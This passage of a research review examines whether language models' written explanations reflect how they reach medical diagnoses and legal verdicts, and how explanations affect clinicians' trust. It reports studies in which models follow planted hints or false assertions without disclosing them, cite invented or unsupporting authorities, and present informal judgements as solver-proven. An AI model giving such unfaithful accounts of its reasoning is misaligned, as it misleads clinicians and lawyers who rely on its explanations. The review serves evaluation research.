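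Surprisingly, the study found a lower score for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by a shortcut and then add plausible clinical language. But a model that used every finding it cited could produce the same result. Suppose it diagnoses a disease whenever either of two findings is present, and a patient has both. Removing either finding leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and both findings score zero, even though the model used them.

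Examination questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In the newborn's case, the heart defect is itself a well-known sign of DiGeorge syndrome, so a doctor who had noticed the facial features could reasonably keep the diagnosis without them. Redundancy would also explain why the score rose with difficulty, since a hard question may depend on a single finding while an easy one may offer many clues that are each sufficient. MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, although only 23 questions counted as hard.

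Unstable answers are another possible explanation. A model that is close to choosing a different option is more likely to be wrong, and almost any change to the question may change its answer. In the study, the less consistently a model answered a question, the higher its score tended to be (the correlation between consistency and score was −0.47). A high score can therefore come from uncertainty as well as from faithful reasoning.

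Removing several findings together would help separate these explanations. If removing two findings together changes the answer but removing either one alone does not, the two were redundant. If the answer stays the same after every finding the model cited is removed, something else must have been enough to produce it. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their deletions may have left redundant clues in place and recommend removing several concepts at once in future work.

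Afolabi and colleagues avoided the problem of unstated diagnoses. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 100 questions. Each model wrote up to five steps of reasoning and had to attach to each step an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a marker showing that text was missing. Their measure, causal density, is

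(1/N) Σᵢ (number of removals that change answer i ÷ number of steps for question i),

where N is the number of questions. It came to about 0.10 for all three models, so roughly one quoted passage in ten was individually necessary.

Removing steps lowered the accuracy of all three models, so the figures do not quite support the researchers' claim that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. The researchers take this claim as a sign that the reasons were often written after the fact. They based it on a comparison between how often removals damaged answers that were first correct and how often they rescued answers that were first wrong. For GPT-5, which was first right on 92 questions and wrong on eight, the published results imply rates of about 5% and 33%, but the second rate rests on just those eight questions. Across all 100 questions, removals harmed more of GPT-5's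 answers than they improved, and its accuracy fell by two percentage points.

Afolabi and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound on the steps' influence, because removing one step at a time misses the effect of steps that work together. The model may therefore have used some of the other 90% of steps, but the result still shows that a clinician can't assume the diagnosis depends on every finding listed in the rationale.

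### Editing the question or the reasoning

Researchers can change a finding instead of deleting it, then check whether the model's reasoning reflects the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They reversed the severity of a condition, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or changed the patient's age or sex.

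One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. The model again chose acetazolamide, and its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness.

The main measure in the study is the chain-decoupling rate:

P(the reasoning does not register the edit and the answer does not change).

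It averaged 72.9% across 11 models whose weights are public. The researchers could not calculate it for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, because for those models they had saved only the answers to the edited questions. The full results for the 11 models, partly calculated from the published totals, are below.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the edit** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
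| **Reasoning does not mention the edit** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Giving the same answer after an edit was often reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed that the original answer remained at least arguably correct in 98.5% of them. The problem is that the models' reasoning rarely took account of the patient described in the edited question.

That evidence is stronger when the reasoning repeats the old fact, as it did for mountain sickness, than when it only leaves out the new one. If a patient's age makes no difference to the diagnosis, a faithful rationale need not mention it. Repeating the old fact and omitting the new one count equally toward the chain-decoupling rate. To check whether their keyword search had missed paraphrases, the researchers had a language model assess the reasoning by its meaning, and the rate was almost the same, at 74.3%.

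The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the edit are harder to excuse. These models always chose the most probable next word, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. The edit evidently changed the answer, but someone reading the reasoning would not know that. About half of these cases came from two models, one of which, Meditron-7B, answered only 24% of the original questions correctly. The clinicians assessed 75 changed answers, and both considered ten of them harmful. In one, the model reclassified a patient who appeared to have sepsis as non-urgent after a change to the patient's age or sex.

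Xu and colleagues also edited the models' reasoning. They cut it short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted filler, and had the model continue from the altered text. Lanham and colleagues had used similar edits outside medicine in 2023, in work showing that written reasoning can misrepresent why a model chose its answer. In the medical test, the median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them the change was no more than 1.6 percentage points. Among nine open models, median accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower when they were asked for written reasoning than when they were not.

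These results show that the models did not need the particular text they had written, but not that they never used it. A model given damaged reasoning still had the intact question and could solve it again. Average accuracy can also stay level when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not cause the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did cause the answer. A model might settle on pneumonia because of a fever and a cough, and then write that the fever and cough suggest pneumonia. That text would come too late to influence the answer but would still name the cues that led to it. Researchers can detect decorative reasoning by editing the text, but to find out whether it names the right cues, they have to change the case.

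Most of the models in this study are small, and newer ones have replaced them. The two trained to reason at length, HuatuoGPT-o1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote much longer explanations, but damaging those explanations still changed the models' accuracy by no more than 1.2 points.

### Planting a hint

A hint is a cue that researchers know about in advance, such as the line giving the answer that Afolabi and colleagues added in their test. If a hint makes a model switch to the hinted option, a faithful rationale should mention the hint.

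Turpin and colleagues used planted cues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that models' explanations could leave out what had driven the answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) summarises later work on models trained to reason at length before answering. These models mention cues more often than others do, but in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues the rate was often below 20%. Arcuschin and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues, which matters because few real patients' records contain a line with the correct answer.

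Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, brought the method to medicine with 1,804 questions and seven kinds of hint. Some hints invoked clinical guidelines, some gave a user's suggestion, and others referred to the model's own earlier response. Each came in two versions, which favoured different options. The scores describe

P(the reasoning mentions the hint, given that the model switched to the hinted option).

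The paper's printed formula omits the condition and counts mentions as a share of all trials. This would lower a model's score for rarely switching answers, and it would not fit the published scores, which reach 84% for a model that resisted hints better than average.

That model was QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason. GPT-4o resisted hints better than the open models did, but mentioned them in only 20% to 30% of cases. The average was below 10% for hints that referred to the model's earlier response or were built into the structure of the prompt. All seven models are now superseded, but the range is still informative. How well a model resists hints is separate from how openly it mentions them, and the kind of hint affects both.

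In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, wrong hints had a much larger effect than correct ones. The wrong hints lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points for GPT-5, 69 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still followed it about as often as the others.

The models should have mentioned the hint in their explanations, even if they followed it only to be cooperative. A line stating the correct answer looks like reliable information from the person asking, and a junior doctor might also defer to it. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, showing the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B. This had almost no effect, and the models chose B in only 1% or 2% of the cases where it was wrong. Turpin and colleagues had found that older models were influenced by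 cues of this kind.

Linzmayer and Elhadad used more realistic misinformation. They were concerned about material such as a diagnostic error that clinicians copy from one note to the next until it reads like established history. They added one false sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or an unsupported assertion that the wrong option was correct. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced.

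| Model | Chose the false option after a fabricated claim | Chose it after a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The stronger models were swayed less, but all three followed the assertion more often than the invented evidence. An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the false option by 71 percentage points, while the same assertion attributed to a patient raised it by only 4.

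The researchers then checked 1,153 of the questions to see whether the models disclosed the false sentence. A model trained to reason produces a long working text and then a shorter response for the user. The working text left out the false sentence in 2% to 19% of cases. The response left out a bare assertion in 73% to 93% of cases, including 87% for GPT-5.4. Makers of the leading commercial models withhold the full working text, so a clinician using one usually sees only the response.

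A false sentence that the response left out had not always misled the model. When GPT-5.4 did not mention a fabricated claim, it had chosen the false option only 2% of the time. Presumably it had often disregarded the claim and had no reason to discuss it. But when it did not mention an assertion, it had followed the assertion 61% of the time. A test that counted every omission as unfaithful would not distinguish between these two kinds of omission.

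Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning omits a hint that changed its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of one option. If those arguments then lead it to choose that option, the written reasoning helped produce the answer, even though it never mentions the hint.

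Linzmayer and Elhadad tested for this with 40 pieces of reasoning in which the small DeepSeek model had reached the false answer without mentioning the false sentence. They cut each piece off at successive points, added the part before the cut to the original question without the false sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Since the false sentence was gone, any increase in false answers had to come from the reasoning. The chance of the false answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through the reasoning with fabricated claims, but not until about 70% of the way through with assertions.

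So the false sentence affected the answer through this reasoning, especially when the sentence contained a clinical claim, yet the reasoning concealed the source of that effect. The later rise for assertions is harder to interpret, since reasoning normally commits to an answer near its end and the researchers did not compare these cases with ordinary reasoning. They also studied only one small model, and chose cases in which the false sentence had clearly influenced it. Still, their result limits what one can conclude from the edits by Xu and colleagues, because a model may not need its written reasoning to answer an ordinary question and yet be misled by it on another.

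### Predicting the next answer

All these tests are designed to find failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for one patient but not for another who differs only in age. If the model gave age as the decisive factor in its first answer, the observer is more likely to predict the second.

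The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, three of them medical: heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The observers were five other language models. They saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is

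(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error and scores 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations helped for every model. Observers' accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

The benefit might have come from general knowledge, since an observer could learn which factors matter from any sensible explanation of heart disease. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about how the particular model decides, beyond general medical knowledge.

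This result is compatible with the low scores in the removal tests. An explanation can help predict how a model treats similar patients even if no single clinical finding was necessary for the present answer, or if the model wrote the explanation after settling on the answer. But even the best explanations left nearly two-thirds of the observers' errors in place. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, the model chose to swerve.

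Mayne and colleagues criticise hint tests because they expect models to stop following hints as they improve, which would leave the tests with nothing to detect. That has not happened yet in medicine, since GPT-5.4 still adopted nearly half of the false answers that Linzmayer and Elhadad asserted. The prediction test is also limited, because its cases are short patient profiles that differ in one or two recorded characteristics and contain no planted cues. A clinician could therefore receive an explanation that correctly describes how a model weighs age and chest pain but omits the copied misdiagnosis that determined its answer for that patient.

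## Do legal language models' verdicts depend on the law they cite?

A legal ruling is correct only if the law supports it. A judge who finds that a prison violated a prisoner's rights bases that decision on a treaty article, and if no article applied, the prisoner should have lost. A medical diagnosis is different because whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on the evidence the doctor cites, such as a fever.

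*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) explains that anyone who cites an authority is telling the reader that it supports the claim, and that US lawyers have a professional duty to verify this before filing. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that the authority must be real and must support the particular point in the relevant jurisdiction and court at the relevant date.

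A language model's citation can fail in three ways. The authority may not exist, it may not support the point, or it may support the point but not have affected the model's verdict. Researchers test for the third failure by changing the authority and seeing whether the verdict changes too, because looking up the authority can't show whether it affected the verdict.

### Authorities that don't exist or don't support the point

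In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024, but was 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced all eight, but the rise shows that a newer model does not necessarily invent fewer citations.

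Models rarely decline to answer when they can't recall an authority. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models, without a search tool, to name the authorities that US courts had cited in particular cases. None scored above 7 out of 100. Twenty of the 21 models each named a specific authority in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers on the recall tasks. Some of these authorities may have been real decisions that the court had not cited.

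Real authorities cited for points they don't support are harder to catch than invented ones. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a user can reject an invented case on discovering that it doesn't exist, but may need substantial legal analysis to see the problem with a real one. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. The tracker includes only errors that somebody noticed, so these figures don't show how common such errors are in filings generally.

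Demir also tested how often models make this mistake. In 1,670 multiple-choice questions, he replaced the holding that a court had attributed to a precedent with a holding from another case, and added "none of these" as an option. Six general language models chose one of the wrong holdings in 38% to 86% of the questions.

Models also often miss such errors in other people's writing. Verma gave fourteen model configurations a legal passage and the text of the authority it cited. When he replaced the authority with an unrelated case, the models caught the error 93% to 100% of the time. When he kept the right case but changed the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic, even if it did not support the claim. Some of the substituted pages may have supported the claim, since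 legal analysts agreed with the study's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

Results are better when the model can read the whole decision. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, asked models whether New York appeal decisions supported, contradicted or did not address 3,396 short claims. The best models were right about 97% of the time, but models were worse at recognising missing support than contradictions.

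Figures for commercial legal research tools are older. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), more than one in six queries to Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI produced misleading or false information, as did a third of queries to Westlaw's tool. In one example, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. The study's error rate counts both incorrect statements and false claims that a source supports a point, so it doesn't show how often the cited sources failed to support the answer.

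LexisNexis said in a response published by Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower error rate. It also said its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" meant that users could open the cited source through a link. Such a link helps users discover that a source does not support the claim it is cited for, but it does not prevent the tool from citing that source.

The study tested 2024 versions of the products, and both companies have since released newer ones. The newer versions can also make mistakes. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. But one brief is not enough to estimate an error rate, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly.

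Some evidence also favours the tools. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions, and scored each answer's accuracy separately from its support in legal authority. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on accuracy.

### Changing the authority

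Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a real and relevant authority affects the verdict by changing that authority. Besides replacing a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" in one test, they used three yes-or-no tasks. A model had to decide whether a state had violated an article of the European Convention on Human Rights, whether a US Supreme Court case belonged to a particular area of law, or whether a confidentiality agreement contained a particular obligation.

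The researchers first gave each model the facts and a question about one authority, such as Article 8 of the Convention. They instructed it to reason step by step, name the law it relied on and finish with a verdict. They then asked about a different authority, such as Article 3, without changing the facts, and compared the two verdicts. All seven models had public weights, and none is among the strongest now available.

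The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses, which is not surprising because the instructions required them to name an authority and the text they received included the correct one. Their verdicts changed much less consistently.

| Task | What the researchers changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
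| European human rights cases | Convention article | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court cases | Area of law | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| US precedents (CaseHOLD) | Name of the precedent | 0–21.7% | Not applicable |

Sadhu and colleagues illustrate the test with an example in which prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent. Article 8 protects private and family life, while Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Of the four possible pairs of verdicts, a model that applied both articles properly would probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

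| Article 8 | Article 3 | Did the verdict change? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | No violation | Yes | Both verdicts are right. |
| Violation | Violation | No | The model is right about Article 8 but gives the same verdict for an article that doesn't fit. |
| No violation | No violation | No | The model is right about Article 3 but misses the violation of Article 8. |
| No violation | Violation | Yes | The article made a difference, but both verdicts are wrong. |

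A judge who asked only about Article 8 could not tell a model that applied both articles properly from one that would find a violation of whichever article it was asked about. Both models would reach the right verdict and cite the right article.

The same verdict can be correct under both articles. If the staff had also tortured the prisoner, they would have violated both, and in many other cases the state has violated neither. This makes the results for all cases hard to interpret. In each comparison of human rights articles, the correct answer for the original article was "violation" in 15 of the 30 cases. If the state had not violated the replacement article in any of the 30, a perfect model would change its verdict in 15 cases, or 50%. Several models came close to that figure.

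The researchers therefore ran a second test using only cases in which the two correct answers differed. A perfect model would change its verdict every time, but no model came close. An unchanged verdict means that one of the model's two answers was wrong. The model might still have applied both articles, one of them incorrectly, so an unchanged verdict does not prove that it ignored the law.

Random mistakes alone would not easily produce such low rates, however. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes on the two questions are independent. Its verdict changes if it is right both times or wrong both times, so the chance of a change is

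p² + (1 − p)².

This is never below 50%, even for a model that guesses. Yet six of the ten results for the two court tasks were below 50%, and only one was above 54%. The models' verdicts therefore seem to have depended partly on something the two questions shared, such as the facts, or on a tendency to give the same answer.

### How much thirty cases can show

With only 30 cases per comparison, the results for individual models are imprecise. In the main comparison, Qwen3-14B changed its verdict in 31% of the human rights cases (95% confidence interval 14% to 48%) and Llama-3.1-8B in 59% (41% to 76%). These intervals overlap, and most differences between models could be due to chance.

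Qwen3-8B never changed its answer when "Doe v. Roe" replaced the precedent, but it gave usable answers to only 18 of those questions, too few to show that it never would. A model that changes its answer 15% of the time would make no changes across 18 questions about one time in twenty.

Even when the article stayed the same, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. In the human rights cases, two of the five models changed their verdicts more often when the researchers replaced the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing than when they replaced it with another real article. A model might properly decide that nobody can violate a law that doesn't exist, so these changes aren't necessarily a sign of instability.

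The samples are large enough to show that naming the right authority is poor evidence that the verdict depended on it. They provide weaker evidence about whether better models would avoid the problem. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that neither greater size nor legal training closes the gap. However, they tested their largest model only on the full samples of court cases, where an unchanged verdict may be correct. Their legally trained model was an approximate reconstruction of the original, and it did no better than three of the general models on the contract cases with differing answers.

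The researchers also estimated which verdict a model favoured after each sentence of its reasoning, by decoding its internal calculations. Once their preferred verdict had stopped changing, the models in the main human rights comparison mentioned the article again in only 20% to 70% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that models may name the article at the start as a formality and then decide from the facts. This remains a hypothesis, because a model can keep using an article without naming it again.

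### When the precedent is redundant

The low rates on CaseHOLD may mean only that the precedent was redundant, and Demir's results support this explanation. He tested ten models available in October 2026 on 406 CaseHOLD questions, first in full, then without the citation to the precedent, and then with only the citation. Removing the citation lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

The models knew something about the precedents, so ignorance does not explain this result. Given only the citation and the five possible holdings, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74.4% of the time, where guessing would score 20%. It scored 83.5% with the excerpt but no citation and 88.7% with both, so either one alone was often enough.

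As in the medical removal tests, a model that gives the same answer may still have used what the researchers removed. Replacing the precedent with one that supports a different listed holding would be more informative, because the citation and the text would then support different answers.

### Derivations that did not produce the answer

A model can also present its conclusion as the result of a formal proof. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether statements followed from clauses in confidentiality agreements. One clause allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party had disclosed it. Strictly, this limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though a lawyer might well say that the limit follows from the clause alone.

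The researchers used a strict standard. A statement H follows from a clause P if H must be true whenever P is, and contradicts P if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise, H is neutral. Once someone has translated both sentences into logical formulas, a program called a solver can check these conditions.

Each model translated the sentences into formulas and then classified the statement after being told to run a solver. Separately, the researchers ran a real solver, Z3, on code the model had written from its own translation. The models often reported that a statement followed from the clause or contradicted it when Z3's result was neutral. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" because the model presents an informal judgement as though the formal procedure had produced it.

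The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Some of the models' code was unusable, and excluding those cases lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. A mismatch shows that the model's answer did not come from the solver, but it doesn't show how the model reached that answer. The model may have tried to work through the formulas and made a mistake.

All five models were nevertheless more accurate than the solver when they worked from the formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.1% when it classified the statements directly and 83.0% when it used the formulas, while the solver scored 74.5% on Claude's translations. The solver could use only what a translation contained, whereas a model could fill gaps with unstated assumptions. A lawyer who saw one of these correct answers beside the formulas might believe the formulas proved it and overlook an assumption that the other party could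 dispute.

### Good legal reasoning and correct predictions

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* that sound legal reasoning matters more than predicting the court's decision. A prediction may be wrong because the case is ambiguous or because the model lacks information that the court had. They also argue that courts in a democratic society get their legitimacy from appropriate reasoning.

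Researchers tested GPT-5.4 on recent European human rights cases about freedom of expression. In such cases, the court usually asks whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Some prompts gave the model an expert's account of these steps, some had it work them out from the court's official guide, and some did neither. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the court's in 22 cases.

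The model usually covered all four steps even without the expert's instructions. Adding them raised the average rating for comprehensiveness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%.

Across 60 rated responses, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was only 0.08. Correct predictions had an average rating of 4.27 and incorrect ones 4.20. The sample is small and most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes a relationship hard to detect. Still, these results give a judge no reason to infer a correct verdict from a thorough analysis, or the reverse.

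*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in three language models' results on an examination for members of Poland's public procurement tribunal. The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the part that required a written judgment, where their faults included incorrect citations of legal provisions.

One of the human rights cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printed material sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful. That finding should have decided the case, because an unlawful interference with free expression violates the Convention. But the model went on to the remaining steps and did not base its verdict on that finding. The court accepted that the interference had a legal basis, partly because the parties had not disputed this, a fact unavailable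 to the model.

A careful reader could notice that inconsistency but couldn't tell whether the precedents in a more coherent answer had influenced the verdict. Raina and colleagues had given the model a list of the precedents the court cited and asked it to place them where they supported its arguments. The citations could therefore be real and relevant even if the model would have reached the same verdict without them. GPT-5.4 also generated internal reasoning averaging about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens (pieces of text) per case, which OpenAI charged for but did not disclose. Raina and colleagues warn that a fluent legal assessment therefore does not guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision.

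## How do explanations change clinicians' trust in correct and incorrect advice?

A decision aid helps most when clinicians accept its correct advice and reject its errors. Many developers and regulators hope that explanations will help clinicians do both. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

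Researchers test whether explanations help clinicians spot incorrect advice by having them diagnose cases with and without explanations. The researchers may ask clinicians how much they trust the aid, record how often they agree with it, or count their correct diagnoses. A persuasive explanation can raise all three without helping anyone spot an error, because agreeing more often with an aid that is usually right produces more correct diagnoses.

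### Good advice with a poor explanation

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined the correctness of the advice and the correctness of its explanation separately. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, with some information about the patient and one suggested finding from the software, such as "pneumonia". Twenty of the suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.

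Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, and the researchers divided the explanations into a better and a worse half. An explanation for a wrong suggestion could still score well. If the software wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, its explanation might point to a real shadow that would also be relevant to bleeding. The paper illustrates the four combinations of right or wrong suggestion and better or worse explanation with these cases.

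| Software's suggestion | Explanation | Effect on clinicians in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (correct) | Good | They were highly accurate, especially with text. |
| Aspiration, or inhaled material in the lungs (correct) | Poor | They were less accurate than with no explanation. |
| Bleeding into the air sacs (wrong) | Good | The explanation misled them into agreeing. |
| Partial lung collapse (wrong) | Poor | The explanation helped them notice the error. |

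Across all the cases with correct advice and a poor explanation, clinicians were 6.6 percentage points more accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 5.7 points more accurate with text alone than with both together. This was because they were more inclined to agree with software that gave written reasons, and its advice was correct in these cases, not because the poor text helped them see the disease.

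When the advice was wrong, the same inclination reduced accuracy, which was 6.2 points lower with text than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with both together. When the text supporting the wrong advice was good, clinicians were 10.1% more likely to agree with the software than when they saw no explanation. They spent an average of 42.8 seconds on these cases, compared with 36.0 seconds on cases without an explanation, so they did not accept the text out of haste.

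Clinicians responded more to the quality of the heat maps. This helped when a good map came with correct advice or a poor map with wrong advice. When the two did not match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. That figure combines poor maps for correct advice with good maps for wrong advice, so it does not show how much poor maps lowered accuracy when the advice was correct. Text and heat maps together gave the best results when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. Another passage in the paper gives the gain as 4.3 points.

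Across all cases, these gains and losses cancelled out, and the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, some of the differences within the groups were no longer significant, but the benefit of combining text and heat maps in matching cases remained significant.

The participants preferred the explanations that misled them most. They thought the four conditions were different AI models, and ranked the one with text highest and the one with heat maps lowest. They judged the one with heat maps to be 17% less accurate, although all four were equally accurate.

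The radiologists rated whether the explanations were factually correct. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this from whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected how the software reached its finding. Suppose the software recognises pneumonia from a metal marker, but its text accurately describes the shadow on the lung. The radiologists would rate this explanation highly, and the experiment would count a clinician's agreement as a success. The software in this study could have produced such explanations, because it chose the finding first and then wrote text to match, in a style learned from radiologists' reports.

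### Heat maps that reveal a bad cue

A faithful explanation should let a clinician notice when software relies on the wrong information. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

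Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps. For this biased model, the maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, that were irrelevant to pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from that level, in percentage points.

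| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat, but they fell well short of making up the loss.

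Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought the faults in the maps were obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the predictions. She has also said that clinicians must understand what an explanation is communicating. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a prediction, but not why. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone must work out that bone density indicates age, that the model is using age to predict pneumonia, and that the prediction therefore deserves little weight. Some participants may not have realized that the model was using age.

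Clinicians may examine such maps less carefully in an online survey than they would at work. Even so, the result is discouraging for detecting advice that is right for the wrong reason. The same biased model would be correct about an 85-year-old who does have pneumonia. If clinicians overlook a visibly irrelevant cue when the rest of the patient's record conflicts with the prediction, they have even less reason to notice it when the rest of the record supports the prediction.

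### How training changes the effect of written reasons

The participants in both of those studies had medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared people with very different amounts of training. Its two main experiments included 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians.

The laypeople judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Software offered a diagnosis for each of 12 photographs and was right about ten of them. One group saw only the diagnosis and the software's confidence in it. The others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how the software changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

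| What accompanied the diagnosis | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. If the software is right in a share *p* of cases, the average effect on accuracy is

*p* × gain when right − (1 − *p*) × loss when wrong.

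With ten correct diagnoses out of 12, the average effect is about 7.7 points for written explanations and 4.7 for the diagnosis with confidence only. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would have the higher average whenever the software was right more than about 58% of the time. A study that reported only average accuracy would therefore favour written explanations, even though they did the most damage when the software was wrong.

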